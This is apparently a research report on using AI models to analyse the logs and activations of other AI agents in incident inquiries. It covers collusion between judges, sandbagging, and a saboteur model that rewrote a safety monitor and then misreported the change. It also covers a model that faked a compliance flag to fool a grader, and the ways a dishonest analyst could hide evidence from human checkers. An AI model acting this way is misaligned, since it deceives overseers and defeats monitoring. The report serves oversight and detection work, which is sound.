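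**The suspect model itself** is the most tempting choice when the developer runs the inquiry. Wiblin notes that AI companies already monitor their models with their own models, because getting permission to use a competitor's is a hassle. He compares this to using a spy to catch the same spy. The usual defence is to mix in staged cases of misconduct and see whether the model reports them. He says companies have not run such tests at scale because most do not yet regard collusion as a problem.

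**A sibling** may be less independent than it seems. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, all the transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mislabelled 82.2% of calls when judging them. The other Claude judges mislabelled between 62.2% and 85.6%. Replacing the suspect with a sibling made little difference in most cases, probably because Anthropic had trained them all to hold similar values. A sibling is more useful if the suspected fault arose in a late stage of training unique to the suspect.

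**Another developer's model** did much better in that experiment, and it may also notice different things. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each found at least one flaw that all the human auditors had missed. The main obstacle is confidentiality, since the logs may contain credentials, unpublished methods or customers' data. The other developer may also have to switch off its model's safety filters, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigators. Investigators can avoid both problems by running a model that anyone can download on isolated machines, though these models are often less capable than the best closed ones.

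**A weaker trusted model** is the cheapest to run and often good enough for narrow questions. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to label cheating in cybersecurity tests, where each task has a defined scope and explicit rules. A weaker model might handle similar labelling in an inquiry if investigators have written down what counts as a violation. It will do worse on open questions, such as why an agent did something.

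Where feasible, another developer's strong model is the best main analyst, with a weaker trusted model to check its work. A developer that cannot share its logs may have to use a sibling of the investigated model instead, and should then put more effort into checking findings that favour the investigated model.

### Trusting a model because it is weak

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out the reasoning behind this kind of trust. They divide the probability that a scheming model causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors. For an analyst, the unacceptable outcome is a false or weaker finding, so the calculation becomes

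$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{will scheme}\mid\text{can})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{will scheme})$$

Nobody can yet measure a model's goals well enough to be confident that the second factor is small. Checks on the analyst's work reduce the third. An argument from inability is an attempt to show that the first factor is so small that the model's goals do not matter.

To test whether a model is unable to scheme, evaluators give it a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. They check whether it can recognise that an overseer with opposing goals can affect whether it succeeds, and whether it can respond by playing along for the time being, evading the oversight or trying to change the overseer's goals. Balesni and colleagues also distinguish between models that can scheme only by writing their reasoning openly, models that can disguise that reasoning in what they write,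 and models that can scheme without writing any reasoning down.

This suggests that investigators can trust a model to different degrees. A model that can scheme only by writing down its plan may still be usable, as long as someone reads its chain of thought. This check would have caught many of the Claude judges that gave false labels, because they had explained their motives.

A low score shows only that a model failed the tasks in the test, so those tasks must cover every relevant ability and resemble the work the model will do. This is a particular problem for AI analysts, because evaluators often test for ambitious schemes, while an analyst can sabotage an inquiry by leaving out a paragraph or changing one label. METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, which is reassuring about an agent that would have to hide a large operation,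 but less so about an analyst. Before relying on an analyst's weakness, investigators should give it a reason to sabotage an inquiry in these small ways and test whether it can do so convincingly.

The model might also do badly on purpose. Balesni and colleagues offer three replies to this objection:

- **The model cannot underperform deliberately.** This would require it to recognise the test and see an advantage in failing. But those are among the abilities under test, so investigators cannot assume that the model lacks them.
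- **Monitoring would reveal the attempt.** This works if the model has to write down its plan. It doesn't work if the model can plan within its activations, unless interpretability tools can detect the plan.
- **Training would bring out the ability.** Evaluators train the model on good answers to very similar tasks and then test it again. This fails if the model can resist the training, if the answers come from a model that was itself underperforming, or if they demonstrate a method that does not suit the model.

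Evaluators can also compare a series of models of increasing size. If a larger model improves at everything except scheming, they should find out why.

These replies are most convincing for a model far behind the frontier. If it is poor at planning, programming and understanding people's aims, it is unlikely to be hiding a talent for deception. The argument is weaker for a moderately capable model, which would be more useful as an analyst. Apollo Research's tests of o1 in 2024 already showed it scheming, so a model that cannot scheme may have to be older than o1 or much smaller than current frontier models.

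Such a model may not understand what the suspect did. Across nine AI auditors, Shenoy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between general capability and success in identifying flaws. This is a rough guide because it comes from only nine models, but it fits with the trouble even GPT-5.6 Sol had following the tampering in the Hugging Face logs.

A capable suspect might also deceive a weaker analyst by predicting what it will miss, even if the analyst is itself unable to deceive people. The researcher who sabotaged the experiments had some success predicting which flaws auditors would find. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the attacks that the researcher expected to be hardest to catch, but there were too few of these attacks to show how strong the pattern is.

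### Proposing and checking findings

Investigators can get some of the benefits of both kinds of model by having the stronger one propose findings and the weaker one check them against the record. The weaker model then only has to decide whether a passage supports a particular claim, which is often much easier than finding the important passage among millions of words.

The stronger analyst should write each finding as a separate claim and give the location of the evidence in the record. An ordinary program can confirm that any quotation is exact. The weaker model then receives the claim and the passage in a new conversation, with plenty of surrounding text. Investigators should take this text from their own copy of the record, because the stronger analyst might cut it off at a misleading point. They should also leave out the stronger analyst's arguments, which could persuade the weaker model.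 The weaker model classifies the record as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not settling it, and a person examines the disagreements and some of the agreements.

The closest evidence on how much this could help comes from combining audits. When Shenoy and colleagues took the better result for each flaw from two audits by the same AI model, Fable 5.1's score rose from 37.1% to 45.5%, with half credit for partly identified flaws. But this gain assumes that someone can recognise the better answer. The human auditors often gave little weight to their correct answers and listed wrong ones beside them, so a checker would have to pick out the correct ones.

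The checker would also have to reject many false accusations. If only 1% of the experiments had been sabotaged, about 98 of every 100 audits in which a human auditor rated sabotage at least 50% likely would have been false alarms. An accusation is easier to check if it comes with a proposed correction. For example, if a stronger analyst claims that a programming error reversed an experiment's result, the weaker model can apply the correction, rerun the program and see whether the result changes.

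Other claims are harder to check in this way:

| Type of claim | What the weaker model can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wrote certain words or ran a command | Whether the entry is in the record | Context elsewhere that changes its meaning |
| One event happened before another | The recorded times and order | Errors in the record, or events missing from it |
| An error changed a result | Whether correcting it changes the result | Other errors that the stronger model did not mention |
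| An agent had a certain motive | Whether each cited passage fits | Contrary passages that the stronger model left out |
| Something never happened | A sample of the record | Rare cases outside the sample |

In the Hugging Face inquiry, a checker could easily have confirmed that an agent submitted a pull request with a harmless-looking description. To detect the deception, it would also have needed evidence that the code was malicious and the credentials were stolen. Accurate small claims can together give a misleading account, so a person has to read enough of the record to judge the whole account.

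Omissions are the main weakness of this arrangement. In one of the sabotaged experiments, all five human auditors identified one major flaw, four of them fully and one partly, but none found the other two. A dishonest analyst could report one real offence and leave out a worse one. The weaker model would confirm the reported offence, and investigators might become more confident in an incomplete account.

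Investigators can ask the weaker model to read a random sample of the passages that the stronger one considered harmless. Suppose it reads $n$ passages and would recognise a bad one with probability $c$. If a share $r$ of the passages are bad, and the checks are independent, the chance that it finds none is $(1-cr)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

$$r \approx \frac{3}{cn}$$

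If the weaker model checks a sample of 300 passages and finds nothing bad, up to about 1% of all the passages could still be bad if the model always recognises bad ones, or 2% if it recognises half of them. This may be enough to support a claim that deception was rare, but it is little use for finding a single decisive act. If ten passages among 100,000 reveal a plot, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing any of them.

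Investigators can reduce this problem by having the weaker model read the whole record first, since it may be cheap enough to run on all of it. The weaker model lists everything that looks suspicious, and the stronger model must then explain each item. To hide one of these items, the stronger model would have to write a false explanation, which someone can check against the record. It could still leave out anything suspicious that the weaker model missed.

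## Dividing the reading of logs between AI agents and people

Whichever models investigators choose as analysts will read far more of the record than people can. People see a small selection of passages and a summary of the rest, so they need to know how both could leave out something important.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at UK AISI, METR and other organisations, recommends that people read some raw transcripts before automating anything. In the guide's example, AI agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. The researchers read some transcripts and found that the agents were refusing parts of the work. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of these refusals, because models refused in many different ways, so the researchers used a language model to find them.

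A typical log-reading pipeline has six steps. A program splits the transcripts into passages, and an AI analyst flags suspicious passages and rates how serious they are. The analyst groups the flags, summarises them, and passes a selection to people.

### From transcripts to a shortlist

Investigators split transcripts into sections because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of very long texts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that even a model that is unreliable at long tasks can read transcripts competently, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a limited stretch of text is much easier.

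But misbehaviour may be spread across several passages. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated judge that their company used to check its food-ordering assistant. The judge caught some problems that were visible in one message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but rarely caught those that depended on several. In one conversation that it passed, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The judge could assess the assistant's response only by using earlier messages, which showed that the order contained dairy.

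An agent may find a password in one passage of a transcript and use it hundreds of pages later. An analyst that reads the passages separately may see nothing suspicious in either. Investigators can reduce this problem by making the passages overlap and giving the analyst a running list of the credentials, permissions and instructions that appeared earlier. They should split the transcripts with an ordinary program, because an AI analyst could leave passages out. They can check that nothing is missing by rejoining the passages and comparing the result with the original.

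Some questions cannot be answered from one transcript, however investigators divide the reading. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer their delivery address. If the assistant has given out another customer's address by mistake, the reply may look the same. Investigators also need to compare two runs to tell whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. When Xu asked models to imagine the second run and compare it with the first, they averaged 50.4%, no better than guessing. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they averaged 90.0%. Investigators should therefore use re-runs to answer such questions.

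AI analysts flag problems better when investigators tell them what to look for. In another of Xu's tests, the assistant sometimes gave an obviously wrong kind of answer, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged about 60%, where guessing would score 50%. When Xu told them to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing, their average rose to 83.8%. The most capable models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may need less help. However, specific instructions help the analyst find only the problems that investigators have thought of. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category so that the analyst can report things that fit none of the defined categories.

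The analyst will also flag a lot of harmless behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for conflicts between developers and their agents. The model sometimes flagged behaviour that it judged to be bad but the developer had not minded, and sometimes blamed the agent for failures that nobody could judge from the log. A model then checked every flag against the evidence and kept only 16,118 of 29,896. This check leaves people with far fewer flags to read, but a dishonest checker could use it to discard the most damaging ones, so people should read a random sample of the rejected flags.

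For rare and serious acts, Kirgis and colleagues advise investigators to focus on avoiding misses, because people can check a small number of flags by hand. Dubois and colleagues suggest saving money by letting the AI analyst stop reading a transcript once it finds what it is looking for. This works for counting how many transcripts contain a refusal, but it is unsuitable for an inquiry, because the analyst could stop at a minor violation and miss a serious one later in the transcript.

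A dishonest analyst could rate a damaging passage as harmless. This is the hardest omission to notice, because people have little reason to look at passages rated harmless. They can detect it only by reading some of those passages themselves or by giving the analyst cases whose answers they already know.

Grouping can hide evidence even after the analyst has noticed it. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied could file problems under only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming orders or the contents of the cart. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of them triggered a failure, because the company's pass-or-fail check responded only to breakdowns and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the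 check failed none.

Zhang and colleagues found the misfiled notes by searching the judge's own text for keywords and comparing the results with its headings. Investigators can do the same with an analyst's notes. They should also read a few passages from every group, including those that look routine, because a dishonest analyst could file a theft of credentials under "configuration problems". If an analyst cannot reliably tell two categories apart, merging them is safer than reporting them separately. Wijk and colleagues did this in one chart, combining attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs.

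### Anthropic's blind audit

A summary can lose the evidence even when the analyst has flagged and rated every passage correctly. This happened in an Anthropic experiment. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether the company's usual pre-release checks would reveal a model that was trying to sabotage the company.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three saboteurs from it, using examples of a model damaging that work, for instance by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. One saboteur learned from flagrant examples and the other two from mostly subtler ones. There were also two benign models, the starting version and a version trained on documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

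The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide their behaviour or evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged work openly. A model that concealed its aims would therefore be harder to catch than these three.

The auditing agent Petri tested all five models with the settings Anthropic would use before a real release. It generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, scored and summarised each transcript, and wrote an overall report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, which would have given him less than four seconds per transcript if he had tried to read them all.

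Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one incriminating transcript, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur rewrote the monitor so that it no longer looked for deception or self-preservation, then reported that it had simplified the detector to save memory.

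In another transcript, a saboteur rightly refused to release a model without authorisation. But in its chain of thought, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. If investigators had left out the chain of thought to shorten the transcript, they would have seen only good behaviour.

Without Bowman, Petri would have exposed only the saboteur trained on flagrant examples. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always identified the other two models' sabotage, but its overall reports did not describe them as saboteurs, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

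An average can hide such evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct instead of 2, the average rises by only about 0.04. In this experiment, even the benign models often behaved erratically, which made a small rise harder to notice. One of them wrote a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better, and the researchers say that all three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved that well.

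Investigators should therefore look at the highest scores and the number of transcripts above some threshold, as well as the average. They can also require the analyst to either mention each highly rated passage in its summary or list it separately with a reason for leaving it out. A program can then check whether any are missing.

Averages would be more useful against a saboteur that did its work only slightly badly. Each transcript might seem to show an honest mistake, and the pattern would appear only across many comparable tasks. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their auditing agents investigate such patterns effectively.

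The result is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and labelling them by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time. Bowman was also unusually experienced in this work, and the saboteurs were easier to identify because they misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

More importantly for an inquiry, the suspects in the experiment were dishonest, but the analyst, Petri, scored them honestly. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those Petri had rated as bizarre. If Petri had given the worst transcripts low scores, he would have spent his two hours reading less incriminating ones.

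### What to demand of an analyst

Analysts should support every claim about what an agent wrote or did with an exact quotation and its location, which makes some kinds of false report much easier to detect. Dubois and colleagues report that models sometimes claim a transcript contains something when it clearly does not, and that requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces such claims. The location also shows whose words are being quoted. An agent's transcript may contain a plan for an attack because the agent wrote it, another agent sent it, or the agent opened a file containing it.

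For counts, dates and charts, the analyst should supply code that produces the result from the original transcripts, and someone else should run it. The code should also print how many transcripts it used. That number could have exposed the omission when the Hugging Face analyst left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure. A reviewer should also read each filter in the code and see how the result changes without it, because a filter that looks reasonable may exclude damaging cases, and rerunning the code would not reveal this.

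Investigators can test some accusations mechanically. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared agents' actions with the list of actions each task required, which confirmed more than 89% of an AI judge's reports of unnecessary or forbidden actions. Real incidents rarely come with such a list, but investigators can compare an agent's actions with the accounts, machines and files it had permission to use. People still need to check other accusations, such as that an agent invented a company policy. In the same study, researchers checked a random 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and found 89.3% accurate.

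The analyst should also return a label for every passage, including those it considers clean, so that a program can detect skipped passages. The analyst could still label a passage without reading it properly, so investigators might also ask for the last action in each passage, which a program can compare with the transcript.

Finally, investigators should keep the analyst's transcripts, instructions and exact model version. Kirgis and colleagues recommend recording what an automated grader received, the criteria it used and what it decided. If the analyst later proves unreliable, investigators can use these records to work out which findings depended on it.

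### Known-answer tests

These demands help people check what the analyst reports, but they do little to show what it has missed. To check for misses, investigators can mix *known-answer tests*, which are cases whose true answers they know, in with the real passages and count how many the analyst gets right. The cases can come from earlier incidents, from models like Anthropic's saboteurs, or from real transcripts that the investigators have altered. Some should look alarming but have innocent explanations, because otherwise an analyst that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

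A perfect score on a few cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an analyst catches bad passages with probability $s$, independently each time. The chance that it catches all of $k$ planted cases is $s^k$. The lowest value of $s$ compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

$$s^k = 0.05$$

With 20 cases, $s$ is about 0.86, so an analyst that catches all 20 might still miss one bad passage in seven. Investigators need 59 cases, all caught, to conclude that it catches at least 95%. These figures apply only to passages like the ones they planted, and catching crude offences is little evidence that the analyst would notice a subtle one.

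A detector's accuracy score also depends on how the behaviour is defined. Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal detector on 400 samples and found that 99% of its labels were correct. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were impossible. Their original definition did not explicitly cover this kind of refusal, so they rewrote it.

Investigators should track the planted cases through to the final summary. Both the judge in the ordering system and Petri flagged the misconduct, but the evidence disappeared afterwards. A test that stopped at flagging would have made both systems look much better than they were. Investigators also need to keep a list of the planted cases where the analyst cannot read it, so that they can remove those cases from the results.

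If a dishonest analyst can recognise the planted cases, it can answer those correctly and lie about the rest. It may be able to recognise them by differences from the real passages that their makers have not noticed. For example, in an earlier version of his benchmark, Xu wrote pairs of values by hand, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. Two leading AI models reviewed the benchmark and approved all of it. A simple statistical test then showed that the other person's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 37,000 times, and Xu had to withdraw three findings.

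To look for similar giveaways, investigators can use an ordinary program to compare the length, dates and format of planted and real passages. They can also give a separate copy of the analyst a mixture of both and ask which passages are planted. If the copy does no better than chance, that is some reassurance, although a dishonest model could pretend not to know.

Investigators can also avoid giveaways by using passages from the incident itself. People read some of them first, record their judgements, and then compare these with the analyst's labels. The analyst has nothing artificial to recognise, but people have to read more.

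### How much people must read

Many teams check an AI analyst by reading a sample of what it flagged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tests AI agents, used this method to check an automated tool for searching logs. This measures false alarms but cannot reveal misses, which people can find only by reading passages that the analyst marked as clean.

The earlier calculation for a weaker model's sample also applies to people. If the analyst has wrongly marked a share $f$ of these passages as clean, people who read $n$ passages chosen at random and recognise every bad one will find at least one mistake with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f = 1\%$, they need to read 299 passages for a 95% chance of finding a mistake, or 598 if they recognise only half of the bad ones.

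The table shows the numbers for other shares. The hours assume that each passage is 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, and takes six minutes to read at the speed used earlier for the Hugging Face transcripts.

| Share of "clean" passages that are bad | Readers recognise every bad passage | Readers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 passages (6 hours) | 119 passages (12 hours) |
| 1% | 299 passages (30 hours) | 598 passages (60 hours) |
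| 0.1% | 2,995 passages (300 hours) | 5,990 passages (599 hours) |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the record. If the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts had contained only a million tokens each, they would have made about 650,000 passages of this length. Two people could read 299 of them in about two working days each, whereas one person would need decades to read them all. By reading less than 0.05% of the record, investigators can find out whether the analyst's mistakes are common.

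As with a weaker model's sample, this reveals little about rare acts. Even if all 299 passages are clean, thousands of bad ones could remain among the 650,000, since one per cent of that total is 6,500.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. Investigators should draw it themselves after the analyst has submitted its labels, so that the analyst cannot predict which labels people will check. They should also draw it from all the transcripts. An agent often behaves similarly in passages from the same transcript, so reading 299 passages from only three transcripts would reveal much less than reading 299 drawn from all of them, and would take as long.

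If the sample does contain a bad passage, investigators should find out what the analyst overlooked, change its instructions, run it again on everything, and check the new labels with a new sample. Correcting that one label is not enough, because one mistake in 299 is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.6%, or more than 10,000 passages in this example.

### Random samples and the highest-rated passages

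Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-rated transcripts, and investigators who trust their analyst's ratings should do the same. Suppose 100 of a record's 100,000 passages show serious misconduct. Someone who reads 299 passages at random has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of the 100. If 50 of them are among the analyst's 299 highest-rated passages, someone who reads those passages instead will see all 50.

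But if the analyst gives all 100 a low rating, the person reading the top 299 will find nothing, while the person reading a random sample still has the same 26% chance. Reading the top of the list is the best way to find misconduct, and reading a random sample is a way to test whether the list is reliable. Investigators should do both and report the results separately, because a high rate of misconduct among the top passages doesn't show how common it is in the whole record.

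Investigators can improve on a purely random sample by sampling from passages where misconduct is more likely. For example, a program could select every passage in which an agent used a password or connected to an outside machine. If it selected 1,000 of the 100,000 passages, and these included 50 of the 100 bad ones, 5% of the selected passages would be bad. Reading 59 of the selected passages at random would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, in about six hours.

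This works only for misconduct that leaves such traces, so some of the sample should still come from the rest of the record. The program must also select passages without using the analyst's ratings, or the analyst could keep a passage out of the sample by rating it harmless.

### What human reviewers miss

Six minutes per passage is optimistic. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading the surrounding context, such as five turns before and after the moment of interest, and an agent's turns can be long. Reviewers also get tired, so they may read the last passages less carefully than the first. In an inquiry of only a few days, people can read perhaps a few hundred passages in total, divided between the top of the list and the random sample.

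People may also lack the expertise to recognise misbehaviour in the logs. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors with AI help fully identified only 17.4% of the flaws. Those flaws were in research code and experimental design, and an agent that writes openly about stealing credentials is much easier to catch. But if reviewers recognised bad passages at that rate, and 1% of passages were bad, they would have to read about 1,720 passages to have a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 299 if they recognised every bad passage they read. To estimate their own rate, investigators can put known-answer cases into the reviewers' sample as well as the analyst's.

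Reviewers also make false accusations. In one batch examined by Zhang and colleagues, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems with the ordering assistant. A second review, which tried to refute each one, confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. An inquiry should put its most serious findings through a similar review before publishing them.

Reviewers may also adopt the analyst's view of a passage before they have formed their own. If the analyst describes a malicious code change as routine maintenance, a reviewer who reads that description first is more likely to agree. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task, had people label each of 200 transcripts before showing them the automatic label. The people agreed with a simple pattern-matching program 91.5% of the time and with GPT-5 83.5%. The comparison favours the program,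 because the study left out transcripts that the program found ambiguous.

Dubois and colleagues likewise advise that reviewers should not know what the analyst said or what result the researchers expect. They also recommend presenting the cases in random order and using several reviewers for questions of judgement. Asking an analyst to explain its rating makes the rating easier to check, but investigators should also withhold the explanation until reviewers have written down their own view.

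Even when the analyst's labels are hidden, reviewers who read only short passages may agree with the analyst about each one and still rely on its summary to understand how they fit together. At least one investigator should therefore read some long stretches of transcript from the beginning, without the summary, and write an account of what the agent was doing and why. The team can then compare this account with the analyst's. The transcripts are so long that a small team can do this for only a few agents, and it should choose those whose motives matter most to the finding.

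## Interpreting activations with AI help

Investigators could read a whole transcript and still miss a motive that the agent never wrote down. They may be able to find it in the model's activations, because a model has to represent information somewhere to act on it.

In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anthropic's researchers examined the case with a tool that describes activations in English, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. According to the descriptions, the line was a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

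Investigators obtain activations by running the suspect model over the saved transcript and recording the numbers it computes. The model does not have to act or answer questions, and it reads the same text as during the incident, so it has no new test to recognise. But investigators must be able to run the model, and the outside team in the Hugging Face inquiry could not run the one behind most of the attack.

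At each of its layers, a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers for every token of text. People cannot read these lists directly, so they usually rely on other AI models to interpret them. When an AI reports on logs, a person can check its quotations against the transcript. A false report about these numbers is harder to catch, because a person can't tell whether a description fits them by looking at them.

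### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for deception, they collect activations from honest and deceptive answers and train the probe to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

The probe flags the passage if the score $s$ is above a threshold. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

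Even a probe with 90% accuracy is too unreliable to support a finding of deception when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive passages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 1% of passages are deceptive, only about 8% of the passages it flags will be deceptive. Investigators can use such a probe to choose passages to read, but not to decide whether the model lied.

A deception probe finds only the kinds of deception its training examples represent. A model that writes a deceptive argument on request may differ internally from one that deceives its operator during an incident. Boxo and colleagues found separate directions in the activations that encoded deception, from 20 in a small Qwen model to nearly 100 in two larger models. A probe that relies on one of these directions could miss deception that appears mainly in the others.

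A *sparse autoencoder* does not need labelled examples. It learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how active the feature is and is zero for most features. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as chocolate or AI regulation. The autoencoder does not name its features, so a person or a model has to label them. It can also fail to learn a feature for something the model represents, so finding no feature for deception does not show that the model wasn't deceptive.

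### Models that read activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to study. They gave the copy a question with a few placeholder tokens, added activations from the original model at those positions, and trained it to answer. They used about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came just before or after the activation.

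They then tested these *activation oracles* on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word with 21% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, the models followed encoded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. The oracle had not learned to express uncertainty, so it often gave an answer even when its confidence was low.

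An oracle can also be right without revealing anything new. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Investigators would then learn only what they could have learned by giving an AI analyst the transcript. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people and then showed them only a person's name. Oracles for the openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, so some of the answers must have come from the models' knowledge.

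The tool that examined the macro case is a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

They report the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

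An NLA does not need a question, so it can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, even before the prompt contained an obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

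NLA descriptions also contain fabrications. One description of activations from a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs are more often right about broad themes than about specific details, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is nothing to compare with an NLA's claims about what the model was thinking.

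The amount of text generated is another problem. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a million-token transcript would produce 500 million tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced this by averaging activations over as many as 256 tokens. At that maximum, such a transcript would need only about 3,900 descriptions. Moderate averaging made a model's invented information easier to detect, because the signal continued throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one position.

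### Where the AI analyst comes in

| Tool | What investigators supply | What they get back | What an AI analyst may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score | How to label the examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large amount of text | A list of active features | What each feature means |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in English | The answer, and often the question |
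| NLA | Activations | A description in English | The description |

In most inquiries, an AI analyst would also choose what to inspect, because the tools produce too much output for people to read. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder on 50 prompts and took the 50 most active features at each token. With only 20 tokens per prompt, that would be 50,000 entries. They had a language model judge whether the features at each position shared a theme, and discarded positions that scored badly. This removed a lot of noise, but a dishonest analyst in the same role could discard evidence.

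The choice of layer also affects the results. In one auditing test, an NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the model revealed the model's hidden motive, but one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave their NLA activations from 28 layers at once. Investigators without such a tool should decide which layers to read before seeing any results, so that an analyst can't report only the layer that supports its account.

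Choosing tokens at random avoids relying on the analyst's judgement, but it can miss short passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, they found fewer signs in its activations than in its writing, apparently because its written suspicions filled only a small part of a long response. As with log reading, investigators should combine random positions with ones the analyst chooses.

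An analyst can influence an oracle's answer through the wording of its question. Simple rewordings shifted scores by about ten percentage points in either direction for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) partly addresses this by asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment", asking again with the options reversed, and averaging the results. Averaging offsets a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a bias towards one of the answers.

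The analyst also writes the account that people read, and it may not understand what the tool found. One model in *AuditBench* cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the AI investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators should keep the raw output of every tool so that someone else can look for clues the analyst missed.

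Researchers usually build oracles and NLAs from a copy of the suspect, which creates a further problem in an inquiry because the tool may be dishonest too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA may report honestly even if the suspect would lie, because training rewards it for describing the activation fully. This gives some reason for confidence, but the reward depends on reconstructing the activation as a whole, so leaving out one small fact may barely reduce it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compared oracles trained on an ordinary model's activations with oracles trained on activations from models that keep a secret word, and reported blind spots for specific concepts. If a version of the suspect predates the suspected fault, investigators could build a second tool from it and compare the two tools.

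### Labelling features automatically

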